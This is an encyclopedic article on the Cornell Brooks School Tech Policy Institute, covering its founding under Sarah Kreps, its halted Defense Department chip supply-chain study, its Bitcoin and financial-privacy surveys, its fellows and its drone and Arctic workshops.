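# The Cornell Brooks Tech Policy Institute: its founding, mission and people under Sarah Kreps

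## How the institute was founded, what it is for and who leads it

The Cornell Brooks School Tech Policy Institute is a research center at Cornell University, in Ithaca, New York, that studies how emerging technologies affect national security and how governments should respond to them. Its subjects include artificial intelligence (AI), drones, semiconductors, cybersecurity and digital currency. The institute is part of the Cornell Jeb E. Brooks School of Public Policy (the Brooks School). Its director is Sarah Kreps, a political scientist and former United States Air Force officer. Cornell's writers shorten the institute's name to BTPI or TPI. On social media it goes by "Cornell Tech Policy Institute", which can be misread as a reference to Cornell Tech, a separate part of the university with its own campus in New York City.

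### The Brooks School and the Tech Policy Lab

The institute's parent, the Cornell Brooks School, is only slightly older than the institute. The school launched on September 15, 2021, according to an interview it gave to the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM, 2022). The school's *Founding Strategic Priorities*, a plan for 2024 to 2028, traces the opening to a four-year faculty review of how to bring together policy teaching and research from across the campus. People at Cornell had been discussing a policy school for five decades before that review began. The stated aim was to unite the university's policy expertise in one school that could take on complex global policy problems.

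The plan lists the Tech Policy Institute as one of five research centers and institutes in the school. The other four deal with health equity, population, infrastructure policy, and politics and global affairs. The institute fits most directly into "data science and technology policy", one of the school's seven chosen areas of focus. The plan puts national and global security first among the matters that new technologies affect. It also sets a goal of doubling the school's research funding from external grants.

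That goal matters because the institute seems to depend on project funding. In the spring of 2024, the school's magazine announced a $5 million gift to endow the directorship of another new unit, the Center on Global Democracy. A profile of the Tech Policy Institute in the same issue mentions no endowment, and the only outside funding it mentions is the Jain Family Institute's support for a single paper on AI regulation (Cornell Brooks School, 2024).

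There was interest on campus in combining technology with policy from the school's first semester. In *Expanding the Scope of Policy at Cornell*, an opinion column for the student newspaper, computer science student Somil Aggarwal urged the school to borrow the methods of technology companies and engineering clubs: hackathons for writing policy proposals, student project teams, and an "accelerator" to help students turn research into legislation. The column does not mention that Cornell already had a unit for technology policy.

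That unit was the Tech Policy Lab. Kreps became its director in 2020, before the Brooks School existed, and became director of the institute in 2022, the year she finished a term as chair of Cornell's Department of Government. Both dates come from her curriculum vitae, and outside support for them is thin. The National Interest's *Sarah Kreps*, an undated author page at a foreign policy magazine, identifies her as director of the "Tech Policy Lab at Cornell University", which confirms her post but not the year. The best independent evidence for the institute is Infoshare's *James Rogers*, a conference speaker page that includes a talk from May 2023. It describes James Patton Rogers, a historian of drone warfare, as a non-resident senior fellow of the "Cornell Tech Policy Institute". The page still places Rogers at a Danish university, which Rogers left for Cornell that fall, so the institute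 very probably had its name and at least one outside affiliate by mid-2023.

A citation that dates a *Cornell Chronicle* profile of the institute to January 24, 2023, does not prove that the institute was running at the start of that year. The Brooks School's magazine published a profile under the same headline in April 2024, and that text covers Rogers's arrival at Cornell in the fall of 2023 and the publication of a book by Rogers the following December. If the *Chronicle*, the university's news service, ran the same article, the citation is probably a year early, and January 2024 would fit.

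The visible difference between the lab and the institute that replaced it is their place in the university. Kreps's older biography describes the lab as a unit of Cornell at large, while the institute belongs to the policy school. The school's planners acknowledged that it was difficult to build a single school out of programs and centers with their own histories, but they did not name the lab as one of these. In the magazine profile, Kreps speaks of founding the institute and does not mention a predecessor. It is unknown whether the lab's staff, money or projects carried over.

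### Purpose and research hubs

In that 2024 profile, Kreps explained why she founded the institute. "It became clear to me," she said, that "technologies and strategies were moving faster than the policy wheels could turn". She added that nobody could safely realize the potential of AI and other new technologies without responsible policies grounded in research. She gave this account about two years after the founding, in the magazine of the school that houses the institute, so it is best read as a statement of purpose. She did not name a particular technology or policy failure that prompted her.

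The institute therefore aims to bring together people who rarely work side by side. Cornell Brooks School says it unites experts from the sciences, engineering and the social sciences to work with policymakers and industry leaders on emerging challenges to national security. Rogers, by then the institute's executive director, said in the same article that staff first try to identify the technologies that pose the most disruptive threat to national security, then put technical experts in touch with policymakers to look for solutions, which may be technical as well as political.

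Rogers gave the example of Jon McCandless, a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell who was trying to commercialize research on semiconductors, the materials used to make computer chips. At the institute, McCandless worked on what new semiconductor technologies would mean for defense, and explained their technical characteristics to policymakers, academics and industry leaders through talks and short policy briefs. His work illustrates how scientists at the institute learn to explain the military consequences of technology they already understand to nonspecialists, in briefings as often as in journal articles.

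In April 2024 the magazine listed five research hubs, the institute's term for groups that each work on one technology. They covered artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, cryptocurrency, supercomputing and drones. Semiconductors had no hub yet, despite McCandless's work, but the institute added one later. Kreps also joined a study of chip supply chains in 2024 with support from the Department of Defense. Brett Reichert, a doctoral student, led semiconductor research at the institute before leaving for the Army in December 2025, according to the institute's social media posts (Cornell Tech Policy Institute, 2026). The new hub fits with the original five because AI and supercomputing both depend on advanced chips.

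The hubs' subjects vary in how closely they relate to security. Drones are weapons as well as commercial products, but cryptocurrency, digital money that works without a central bank, raises questions about financial regulation and privacy that reach well beyond defense. The institute's staff nevertheless still placed themselves "at the intersection of emerging technology and national security" in March 2026, using almost the same words as the headline of the 2024 profile.

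The school's magazine staff wrote in that profile that the institute "has positioned itself as a leading authority" where national security meets technology policy. This is the school's own judgment of a center that was then around two years old, and the article includes no comparison with other centers. Kreps was taking calls from the White House about elections and democratic participation in an era of AI, and was answering several media requests a week. More students wanted to work as research assistants than the institute could take on. These details also come from Kreps and the school, without figures, but they are specific enough to show that officials and journalists were consulting her. They are weaker evidence of demand for the institute as a whole, because most of the attention described went to its director.

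### Sarah Kreps

The institute's agenda closely follows its director's career. Kreps studied environmental science and public policy at Harvard, took a master's degree at Oxford in 1999, and spent four years as an active-duty Air Force officer. Brookings, the Washington research organization where she holds a fellowship, lists her work in those years as acquisitions and foreign area officer. In the first role she managed the development and purchase of advanced surveillance technology, and in the second she specialized in Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. She worked on advanced systems at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites, from 2003 to 2005, and then in the Air Force's international affairs office until 2006. She completed a doctorate in government at Georgetown University in 2007 and joined Cornell the following year.

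She had therefore seen military technology from the buyer's side before she studied it as an academic. Her first book, *Coalitions of Convenience* (2011), dealt with a more traditional question: why the United States fights some wars with allies and others largely alone. *Drone Warfare* (2014), which she wrote with the philosopher John Kaag, examined the growth of military drone programs, their effect on public accountability and proposals to regulate them internationally. She published a second book on drones, *Drones: What Everyone Needs to Know*, in 2016. She also wrote a report with Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations on limiting the spread of armed drones.

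Her work on war finance rests on a related concern. During a fellowship at the Council she told Zenko, in *Ten Whats With…Sarah Kreps*, that the taxes Congress once levied to pay for wars had also created a link of accountability, because people dislike parting with their money and so had a reason to watch how the government used it. In *Taxing Wars* (2018) she argued that the United States had come to rely on borrowing instead, which spares citizens an immediate sacrifice and weakens their incentive to scrutinize a war. Drones raise a similar problem, since a government that sends machines puts fewer of its own soldiers at risk. In both cases Kreps was asking what happens to democratic control when fighting requires less sacrifice from the public.

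*Social Media and International Relations* (2020) extended the question to civilian technology. In it, Kreps argued that social media favor autocracies by helping them stay in power and giving them a means of interfering in the political debates of democracies. That year she also took over the Tech Policy Lab and became a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, where she researches technology and international relations. Her later work has turned increasingly to AI, including experiments on public trust in it. According to her profile at eCornell, the university's online education arm, she has eight books, including *Harnessing Disruption*, which was forthcoming at the time.

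Kreps has published on drones, AI and cybersecurity, the subjects of three of the five original hubs. The other two cover cryptocurrency and supercomputing. She is a senior fellow at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a research group, but none of her books is obviously about supercomputing. In 2019 she advised Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign on foreign policy.

### James Patton Rogers and the division of roles

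Rogers came to the institute from a narrower field, the history of weapons, particularly drones. JAPCC's *James Rogers*, a biography from a military air power center current as of February 2022, lists an assistant professorship in war studies at the University of Southern Denmark (SDU) and an associate fellowship at LSE IDEAS, the foreign policy think tank of the London School of Economics, but no post at Cornell. By then Rogers was advising the United Nations and a British parliamentary group on drones, and had become country director of a NATO-supported project, Vulnerabilities of the Drone Age, in 2020. SDU's page *James Patton Rogers* records a later promotion to associate professor and now lists Rogers among its alumni, with Cornell as the affiliation.

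Rogers moved from non-resident fellow to first executive director in the fall of 2023 and also became a senior lecturer in the Brooks School. That December, Rogers published *Precision: A History of American Warfare*, which covers American strategy and weaponry from the First World War onward. Rogers also edited a handbook of drone warfare with 37 contributors, including Kreps. In *BTPI leads NATO policy work on drone warfare* (2024), Cornell University credited Rogers's 2022 address to the UN Security Council with contributing to two UN declarations, which aim to keep emerging weapons technology away from violent non-state groups. The university's account is too brief to show how much the speech shaped those texts.

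The two leaders' duties overlap, and the sources do not set out a formal division. The clearest statement is in an undated eCornell profile, which credits Rogers with "overall strategic and operational leadership" of the institute. Taken literally, that would leave little for a director to do. According to the magazine profile, in the arrangement's first year Kreps was on sabbatical, writing a book and working on AI regulation, while Rogers concentrated on collaboration between scientists, defense experts, officials and companies. Kreps described the shortage of places for student assistants as a problem she and Rogers shared. A plausible reading is that Kreps sets the intellectual direction and is the institute's main public voice, while Rogers runs its programs and leads the drone work, but no one at Cornell describes it that way in these accounts.

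Their titles add to the uncertainty. The university's September 2024 press release called Kreps "Co-Director" and Rogers "Executive Director", but other Cornell profiles call Kreps the director, as the magazine had five months earlier. The press release ends with the name of Giles Morris, who was the Brooks School's assistant dean for communications and a contributing writer for the magazine, so if "Co-Director" was a mistake, it did not come from an outsider. The title may reflect an informal sharing of duties, or it may be an error. In December 2025, the institute itself referred to Kreps as director and Rogers as executive director.

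Rogers may have left the institute for King's College London or may hold posts at both. The college's page *James Patton Rogers* lists Rogers as a lecturer in security and technology in the Department of War Studies and the leader of a $1.5 million project on keeping autonomous weapons from violent non-state groups. The page does not date the appointment, but it includes a 2025 book on drones that Rogers wrote with Kreps, so the two were still publishing together shortly before the page went up.

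## Two funded projects: chip supply chains and financial privacy

In late 2024 the institute began a $3 million study of the semiconductor supply chain, the series of companies that design, make, package and test computer chips. Congress provided the money and the Department of Defense managed the award. The researchers wanted to know where an adversary could tamper with a chain in which many of the companies do not know one another.

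A chip designer typically buys its software from one firm and sends its plans to another for manufacture. The manufacturer relies on specialist makers of machines and chemicals, and other companies package and test the product, often in other countries. Each firm knows the companies it buys from but may know little about those companies' own suppliers. A hidden change made several steps back can therefore reach the final buyer without anyone having had a reason to look for it. The Department of Defense's *Semiconductor Supply Chain and Cybersecurity Assessment*, the funding notice for the study, said that even a minor disruption early in the chain could have large effects later, and that companies were so busy defending against existing threats that they had little capacity to anticipate new ones.

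### The award from Congress

The legal basis was Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, the annual law that sets military policy. Inside Government Contracts' *Key Supply Chain Provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act* (2024) summarized the section as requiring a pilot program in which the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center would work with American chip manufacturers. The department's notice cited the same section but gave the central role to Cornell. Companies could join as the university's partners if they supported chip production in the United States and supplied components for defense or national security systems.

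The department planned a single award and negotiated only with Cornell. The application window ran from October 11 to 18, 2024, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain And Cybersecurity Assessment*, a listing on the grants website GrantExec. Officials wanted a recipient with a strong background where emerging technology meets national security, which is almost exactly how the institute describes itself, and preferred one close to active chip companies. The award therefore shows that the institute had support in Washington, but it is little evidence of how the institute compares with other research centers.

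The department planned to fund the work through a cooperative agreement, which gives the federal agency a substantial part in the work. Its notice also calls the award a grant. The work was to run from November 2024 to November 2025. The money could pay only for salaries, benefits and overhead, so the harm from any interruption would fall almost entirely on staff.

### How the researchers planned to find weak points

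The institute's plan began with case studies of Stuxnet, the attack on Hezbollah's pagers and the CrowdStrike failure. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by taking over their industrial controllers. The pagers, which the Lebanese group Hezbollah had bought for its members, exploded in September 2024 because Israel had hidden explosives in them before delivery. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, accidentally crashed millions of Windows computers around the world with a faulty software update.

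None of these was a breach of a chip company, which the department had asked for in its outline of the case studies, but they are still useful comparisons. Stuxnet and the pagers both involved sabotage through equipment that the victims trusted, Stuxnet through code and the pagers through physical alteration. The CrowdStrike failure shows that a widely used supplier can do great damage without any attacker, a risk that a study would miss if it considered only attackers.

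Because three famous cases cannot show how often such incidents happen, the department wanted a statistical analysis of cyberattack databases to establish what kinds of attack were common, where they came from and whom they hit. Interviews with regulators, policymakers and experts from industry and cybersecurity would add detail. However, the databases contain only attacks that someone noticed and disclosed, and successful tampering with hardware may go unnoticed for years.

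The next step was a typology of threats, a classification of the ways someone could compromise the chain. Different threats call for different defenses. Inspecting finished chips might reveal an unauthorized circuit, for example, but it would not stop a thief from copying the design files. The department's own list of dangers included ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), "zero-day" attacks on flaws the maker does not yet know about, sabotage of equipment, and employees who misuse their access.

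The researchers also planned to map which suppliers sell to whom. This would reveal companies that many others depend on, including some that the final buyer has never heard of. The mapping is probably the hardest step to carry out from outside the industry, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their supplier lists private. That may be one reason the department wanted chip companies to take part.

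The team would then run stress tests on the Cyber Test Range, the institute's laboratory for finding hidden weaknesses in critical hardware. The department's outline calls for tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency, such as a ransomware attack or a geopolitical crisis, and doesn't mention a laboratory. Officials can learn from such a discussion who would have to act and what information they would lack, but only a test on real equipment can show whether a suspected weakness exists.

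Finally, the institute was to deliver classified and unclassified reports to Congress. In the classified reports, the researchers could describe particular vulnerabilities to lawmakers without publishing details that attackers could use.

It is unclear how many of these steps the team finished. The government halted the work four or five months into a twelve-month schedule, so the final reports were almost certainly incomplete. The case studies came first and are the part most likely to have been finished.

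### The stop-work order

In the spring of 2025 the Department of Defense ordered the institute to stop work under the agreement. The institute laid off staff, and the Cyber Test Range went dormant.

Cornell dates the order to April, but Kreps told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, for its article *Funding Cuts Jeopardize U.S. Chip Supply Chain Study* (2025), that it came in mid-March. If the order was one of the more than 75 stop-work orders Cornell received from the department on April 8, it was part of an action against the whole university. The government might have had a separate reason for an order in mid-March, about three weeks earlier.

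Cornell's president, Michael Kotlikoff, said that the April orders affected research on national defense and cybersecurity, 607NewsNow reported. His examples included jet engine materials, robotics, superconductors and cancer research, but not the chip study. News reports at the time put the total freeze at over $1 billion, but Kotlikoff said the university had no information confirming that figure.

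The government's grounds for the freeze concerned Cornell's conduct, not the quality of the chip study or the need for it. Scientific American's *Trump's Cornell Funding Freeze Could Make U.S. Troops Less Safe* described the freeze as part of a pattern of federal action against universities over campus protests and diversity programs. The Department of Education was investigating Cornell over alleged antisemitism connected with pro-Palestinian protests, and over diversity efforts that the administration considered discriminatory. Cornell's leaders said they were still trying to learn from federal officials why the funding was frozen.

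Kreps warned that halting the study posed a risk to national security. She was defending her own institute's funding, but the department had made much the same case a few months earlier, when it said in its notice that forecasting cyber threats to the chip industry was "urgently needed" to protect public and private investment. The size of the loss is harder to judge, because a one-year study would not have repaired any weakness unless Congress and the companies acted on its findings.

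Other Cornell laboratories were in a similar position. Scientific American's sources said the Air Force paid a large part of the core running costs of the university's x-ray facility, so the freeze also kept the facility from starting new civilian projects. The test range seems to have been vulnerable in the same way, since it depended on staff paid from one federal award.

Cornell's own accounts of the halted research should be read with some caution, because the university had good reason to choose its most sympathetic projects and describe them in the strongest terms. It responded to the cuts with a publicity campaign, which The Cornell Daily Sun, the student newspaper, described in *'Research Matters'*. The provost, Kavita Bala, told the paper that the campaign was meant in part to communicate the value of Cornell's research to national security and the economy. By then the university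 had received more than 120 stop-work orders from across the federal government, and Cornell's interest in publicizing the cuts does not cast doubt on the orders themselves.

### The test range since the order

By the fall of 2025, the institute was holding live demonstrations on the Cyber Test Range. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the charitable organization of Craigslist's founder, has also given $140,000 for the range. That is less than 5 percent of the federal award. It could support demonstrations and some testing, but it is hardly enough to map the national supply chain.

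In November 2025 Cornell reached a settlement with the government. Thomas Lewis, the university's graduate dean, said the agreement would restore more than $250 million but that there were "continued threats" to grant programs and to the federal agencies that work with Cornell, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2026). The newspaper did not list the restored awards, and no source establishes whether the chip study resumed. The study's award was due to end that November, so the institute would have needed an extension as well as the unspent money.

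Some work on chips appears to have continued. Reichert, the doctoral student who led the institute's semiconductor research, stayed until December 2025. That could mean that the federal study was revived, or that the institute paid for a smaller effort with other funds.

### The Bitcoin Adoption Index

Private funding poses a different problem because the institute's research on digital money relies on organizations that favor Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, though NATO and the Royal Navy have funded other work there.

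The financial privacy project began before the chip study. In May 2024 the institute announced a $1 million grant from the Human Rights Foundation and the Reynolds Foundation to study how people under authoritarian governments use Bitcoin and stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The original plan was to survey 1,000 people in each of about 12 countries and interview some users in depth, according to TFTC's *Cornell Initiative to Research Bitcoin's Potential in Promoting Financial Freedom* (2024), an article on a Bitcoin news site. Kreps said that anyone whose government threatens its critics' assets understands why financial freedom matters to democracy. The project also aimed to raise public awareness of the technology's benefits, although researchers had not yet measured them.

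The project then roughly doubled in scope. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the polling company Morning Consult asked 25,880 people in 25 countries 125 questions, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *When the Banks Don't Work, Bitcoin Does*. The researchers also conducted about 250 interviews. El Salvador, Venezuela and Nigeria had the largest shares of people who had ever owned bitcoin. The researchers concluded that people in these countries used it mainly to get around unstable currencies and unreliable banks. Across the survey, 58 percent of respondents did not know that the supply of bitcoin is capped at 21 million coins. Average trust in Bitcoin was 4.67 out of 10, according to CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin averages 4.67/10 trust score across 25 countries in Cornell survey*.

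El Salvador fits the researchers' explanation badly. CryptoSlate listed it among the countries with the least financial stress, yet it was among the leaders in bitcoin ownership. Its government made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, so official promotion may explain much of the ownership there. The ownership measure also counts someone who once owned a little bitcoin the same as someone who relies on it every week. CryptoSlate cautioned that a correlation between financial stress and adoption does not prove causation.

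Kreps presented early findings at the 2025 Oslo Freedom Forum, an annual Human Rights Foundation event, though the project was not due to finish until May 2026. She and her team recommended education programs about Bitcoin, support for tools that let people hold and send it directly, and trials of Bitcoin payments in humanitarian crises, according to The Trebuchet's *Global Bitcoin Adoption Index Unveiled at Oslo Freedom Forum*. All three would increase the use of Bitcoin, although low trust and poor understanding could equally have led the team to recommend stronger consumer protection.

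### The financial privacy study

In January 2026 the institute started its next project on digital money, a two-year study of Americans' attitudes to financial privacy. Its partners were the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Fedi, a company whose app combines a Bitcoin wallet with private chat. The three organizations wanted to know what people would give up to keep their financial data private, and how regulation and prosecutions affect the public and the developers who build privacy tools. The design combines nationally representative surveys with interviews of developers in the United States (Fedi, 2026). The partners planned four reports, the first in April 2026. Fedi did not give the budget or say who was paying.

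The first results came out on July 22, 2026, about three months late. The researchers surveyed 2,200 adults online and weighted the answers to match the adult population. According to PR Newswire's *Financial Privacy Is Rare Common Ground Among Americans, National Survey Finds* (2026), a press release from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, 68 percent wanted companies either never to collect their financial data or to do so only with explicit consent each time. Republicans, Democrats and independents gave similar answers:

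| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose privacy over convenience | 59% | 61% | 57% |
| Chose privacy over crime prevention | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Would limit access to themselves and their bank | 81% | 77% | 78% |
| Would accept any government access | 11% | 14% | 13% |

The parties agree to a striking degree, but not always in favor of privacy. Each party was split almost evenly on crime prevention. That result also seems to make the low figures for government access harder to interpret, because the police usually need access to financial records to investigate financial crime. People may reject access in general and still accept it for a purpose they support.

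The researchers also asked people to choose between imaginary payment services that differed in price, ease of use, acceptance by merchants and handling of data. This is a better test than asking whether privacy matters, since people have to weigh privacy against other things they want. Data sharing influenced choices about as much as price and merchant acceptance. People's actual behavior was less consistent. In the previous year, 77 percent had done something to protect their privacy, such as paying in cash, but only 11 percent had used a virtual private network, which hides a person's internet traffic, and 4 percent had used the encrypted messaging app Signal. The press release contains no findings from the interviews with developers. The partners expect to publish the next study in January 2027.

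### Funders and independence

Kreps is a senior fellow of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, so she belongs to both the academic partner and the advocacy-minded one. Her coauthor on the first report, Renee Sorchik, appears in the July press release as a Cornell researcher, but six months earlier Fedi had introduced Sorchik as the Bitcoin Policy Institute's vice president of research. Sorchik may have changed jobs or may hold both posts, but either way she and Kreps both had ties to an organization with a stake in the subject.

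According to the Cointelegraph article *Fedi, Cornell And Bitcoin Think Tank Launch US Financial Privacy Study*, Cornell was the academic partner, Fedi contributed knowledge of products and users, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute handled policy and communications. Cornell Brooks Public Policy described all three as leading the study in its announcement, so it is uncertain who had the final say over the questions.

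Before the first survey results appeared, Fedi called the work "independent research" but also wrote that the researchers shared a belief in privacy as a practical requirement for freedom and economic life. Researchers with strong convictions can still run a fair survey, and nothing in the published figures suggests that anyone altered the data. The greater risk is in how questions are worded and which answers are publicized. The July headline, for instance, is about common ground on privacy, while the even split over crime prevention appears only as evidence that the parties agree.

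The Bitcoin Policy Institute also published findings from the earlier 25-country survey in *Bitcoin, Financial Freedom, and the New Global Divide*. The paper acknowledged that ownership remained low and that many people found bitcoin volatile, confusing and untrustworthy. It called this "an opportunity" and suggested that education and targeted messaging could "convert curiosity into confidence". That is advice for promoting a product, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's stated aim of neutral research.

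Some safeguards exist. The July press release discloses Kreps's fellowship, and the full privacy report is free to read. An outside company, Morning Consult, did the survey fieldwork for the *Global Bitcoin Adoption Study*. On the study's page, the institute names both funders and promises to release anonymized data, interview guides and methods for anyone to reuse. Outside researchers could use these to check the analysis, but they could not undo the effects of a badly worded question.

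Neither announcement of the privacy study includes a similar promise to release data, or mentions outside review or any rule to keep the partners from influencing the findings. Kreps does not discuss her two roles in either announcement. When the study began, Cointelegraph asked the Bitcoin Policy Institute for further comment but had received no reply by publication.

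## Fellows, students and events: drone workshops and Arctic crisis simulations

Outside its large funded studies, the institute works mainly through its fellows, most of whom have another job or are still studying. Social media posts, Cornell articles and biographies on other organizations' websites name more than a dozen of them between 2023 and 2026. These are only a sample of the fellows, and some have since left.

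### Grades of fellow

The institute does not seem to have published definitions of its fellowship titles, but it uses them fairly consistently. Senior fellows are established scholars or officers, those titled simply "fellow" tend to be doctoral students or recent PhDs, and junior fellows are students. "Non-resident" describes where people work, so a senior fellow can also be non-resident. There is also at least one "Director's Fellow", John Miller. In January 2026 Miller gave a seminar on the shift from expensive military drones to cheap, mass-produced ones like those the Chinese company DJI sells to consumers, according to the social media feed of the Cornell Tech Policy Institute (2026).

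Paul Lushenko, a senior fellow, is a lieutenant colonel in the US Army who earned his doctorate at Cornell on an Army scholarship. While there he was also the institute's deputy director, according to Small Wars Journal's *Paul Lushenko*, an author page that probably dates from 2022 or 2023. He is now chief strategist of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to counter small drones. War Room's *Paul Lushenko*, a page in the Army War College's online journal, confirms that post, and Potomac Officers Club's *Paul Lushenko*, an undated speaker biography, lists both the post and the Cornell fellowship. In February 2026 Lushenko spoke at the institute in a personal capacity, drawing on his military experience and his research on drones.

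Keith Carter, a retired Army infantry officer, served eight combat tours and earned a doctorate in political science, according to the U.S. Naval War College's faculty page *Keith L. Carter, Ph.D*. Carter studies how technology changes military organizations. The institute called Carter a senior fellow in February 2026, but the Pritzker Military Museum & Library's undated biography, *Keith L. Carter*, lists Carter as a "former senior non-resident fellow". Carter has probably left the institute since February, unless it was using an old title.

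The historian David Silbey became a senior fellow in December 2023, according to posts by the Cornell Brooks School Tech Policy Institute (2025). He teaches at Cornell and helps run its program in Washington. He studies the industrialized wars of the twentieth century and the guerrilla campaigns, insurgencies and terrorism that weaker opponents used in response. His author page at the bookseller AbeBooks, *David Silbey*, lists books on the British Army in the First World War, the Philippine-American War and the Boxer Rebellion in China. Although these subjects are far from emerging technology, the weaker opponents he studies faced a problem similar to that of armed groups that now fly cheap drones against well-equipped armies.

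Jean-François Bélanger works at the Royal Danish Defence College. In September 2025 he gave a talk at the institute on whether Europe could build a credible defense of its own. The institute called him a non-resident fellow, while *Jean-François Bélanger*, a biography from the British defense think tank RUSI, gives him a senior title. He has also held a research fellowship at the University of Southern Denmark, where Rogers used to work, and that connection may have brought Bélanger to the institute.

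The doctoral fellows are closer to the institute's daily work. Adi Rao, a PhD candidate in government, was a fellow by the spring of 2024 and has written with Kreps about AI regulation. The Jain Family Institute's *Adi Rao* describes a joint fellowship with the Brooks School and also lists cyberdefense, the politics of outer space and semiconductor supply chains among his subjects.

Avishai Melamed, another doctoral fellow in the same department, specializes in space policy. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *Strategic Orbit* (2025), he said the idea of space as a place to fight had gone from speculation to "something close to a truism". He thought the likelihood of war there depended largely on politics, and that overcrowding might prove a greater threat. Fragments from one collision can destroy other satellites and produce more fragments, until parts of space become unusable for generations. He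 also said that governments now rely on private companies for services in space and have to make those companies' systems fit public needs and procedures. The newspaper introduced him as a PhD candidate and did not mention the institute.

The institute's fellows include officers, academics and engineers, as it intended, but most of those whose backgrounds are public are political scientists or historians. Several have served in the armed forces or teach at military colleges. Apart from students, the only obvious engineer is McCandless, the semiconductor researcher. The institute can therefore draw on people who know how armed forces buy and use technology, but it may be less well placed to ask whether they should use a particular technology. However, one fellow, Joshua Greenberg, attended a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in November 2025 on precision weapons and the Pentagon's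 policy for limiting harm to civilians.

### What students get

Junior fellows come from technical fields as well as policy. In December 2025 the institute featured a mechanical engineering student who was training as an Air Force reserve officer cadet and hoped to join the Space Force. The student researched how advances in computing change warfare.

Other junior fellows have gone to conferences. One attended a November 2025 meeting of a national network of 58 clinics that give free cybersecurity help to organizations with few resources. Another went to the Grace Hopper Conference in Chicago, a large gathering of women in technology. It is unclear whether the institute paid for either trip.

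Students can also work as research assistants. Kreps called the shortage of places in 2024 "a good problem to have", according to India Education Diary's *Cornell University’s Brooks School Tech Policy Institute Explores Intersection of National Security*, a reprint of a Cornell article. She thought students could see how relevant the work was to their careers. The layoffs that followed the 2025 stop-work order probably made it harder to add places, since assistants need supervision.

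Fellows also meet visitors in small groups. In November 2025 they talked with Chris Ellis, an Army officer with a Cornell doctorate who studies how people and governments prepare for disasters. In March 2026 they had breakfast with Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, a historian and former president of Iceland, whom Cornell had invited to give a series of public lectures.

### Talks

The institute's public talks have become more frequent and their speakers more varied. In late 2023 its early guests included two from Cornell, Rebecca Slayton on the history and future of cybersecurity and Christopher Earls on the use of AI in scientific discovery. In September 2024 the institute advertised a lecture on digital surveillance and repression by Ron Deibert, whose laboratory at the University of Toronto investigates spyware. In May 2025 Anatoly Levshin of Harvard spoke at the institute about how states might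 use AI's predictive and inventive abilities against their rivals. By February 2026 the institute was running a weekly series called Tech Talks.

Herb Lin, a Stanford scholar of cybersecurity, was due to speak on February 26 on "When AI Safety Isn't Enough: Managing Risk at the AI/Nuclear Weapons Nexus". The title implies that an AI system that behaves as intended could still be dangerous if a government connected it to nuclear forces. The institute announced the talk but does not seem to have published an account of it.

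On February 27 the institute hosted Jennifer McArdle, a director of the American subsidiary of Helsing, a European company that makes military AI. She spoke to students about "software-defined warfare", in which armed forces gain an advantage by updating the software in their weapons as well as by buying new ones. She also discussed Helsing's approach to using AI responsibly, though she had a commercial interest in defending the company's products.

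A week later the guest was Chinasa Okolo, a policy specialist at the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, who had recently completed a doctorate in computer science at Cornell. The institute did not report what Okolo said.

Eric Wenger, a Cornell graduate who works on technology policy at the network equipment company Cisco, spoke to more than 250 students in January 2026. This is the only audience figure from these months. It is poor evidence of attendance at the institute's own series, because the institute publicized the talk but did not say that it was the host.

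### The NATO drone workshop

The institute's best-documented event is "Full Spectrum Drone Warfare 2050", a workshop held at Cornell in late August 2024. Rogers ran it with Dominika Kunertova, then a senior researcher at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. "Full spectrum" meant drones on land and at sea as well as in the air. Ukraine had already used explosive sea drones against Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and the participants considered how much further drone warfare would change.

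The workshop was part of a larger project by the two centers. NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme, which supports research by scientists from member and partner countries, helped fund it. The institute received $65,000 in April 2024, about 2 percent of the chip award. That is enough to bring experts together and pay for a report, but not to buy or test much equipment.

Rogers and Kunertova planned workshops where researchers and practitioners, including Cornell graduates working in industry, would identify what might lead armed forces to use more drones. The organizers would then advise NATO's members and partners on how drones and drone defenses were likely to develop. Cornell University described this growth in drone use as part of a "Third Drone Age" but did not define the phrase. The first age was most likely when the United States had few rivals in armed drones, and the second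 when other states and armed groups acquired them. In the third, drones would be common on land and at sea, and armies would use them in much larger numbers.

Rogers had used this approach before coming to Cornell. In *The Vulnerabilities of the Drone Age* (2022), Rogers and Kunertova drew on three earlier workshops, funded by the same NATO program, to analyze the spread of drones to hostile states and armed groups. The partner was also the same, so the 2024 project largely continued work that Rogers brought to the institute.

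Unlike the earlier project, the 2024 project does not seem to have produced a public report yet, and there is no sign that NATO has changed a policy because of it. The closest thing to a result is *Embracing Drone Diversity*, a later paper by Kunertova on five challenges that Western armed forces face in adapting to drone warfare. Kunertova had left ETH Zurich by then and published the paper through an institute at King's College London, which now lists Rogers as a lecturer. Her biography lists NATO's science program as a supporter of her drone research but does not mention the Cornell workshop. Some of the workshop's ideas may also have gone into a book on ground, sea and swarming drones that the Tech Policy Institute promoted in November 2025.

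The institute led a small research project that NATO supported. Its advice may have reached officials in private, but no public record shows what they did with it. On this evidence, Cornell's September 2024 headline that the institute "leads NATO policy work on drone warfare" was too generous.

### The Arctic simulations

In February 2024 the institute publicized an article by Rogers on the spread of drones among Arctic states. By late 2025 it was organizing events on the region, beginning with a panel on scientific and technological cooperation at the Arctic Circle Assembly, a large annual conference in Reykjavik.

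The institute's first Arctic crisis simulation that fall was the Svalbard Consensus, a workshop it co-hosted in London on November 19 and 20, 2025. Loughborough University was a partner, and the Royal Navy funded the workshop. Participants used an invented crisis to explore how technology, critical infrastructure and climate change are altering security in the Arctic.

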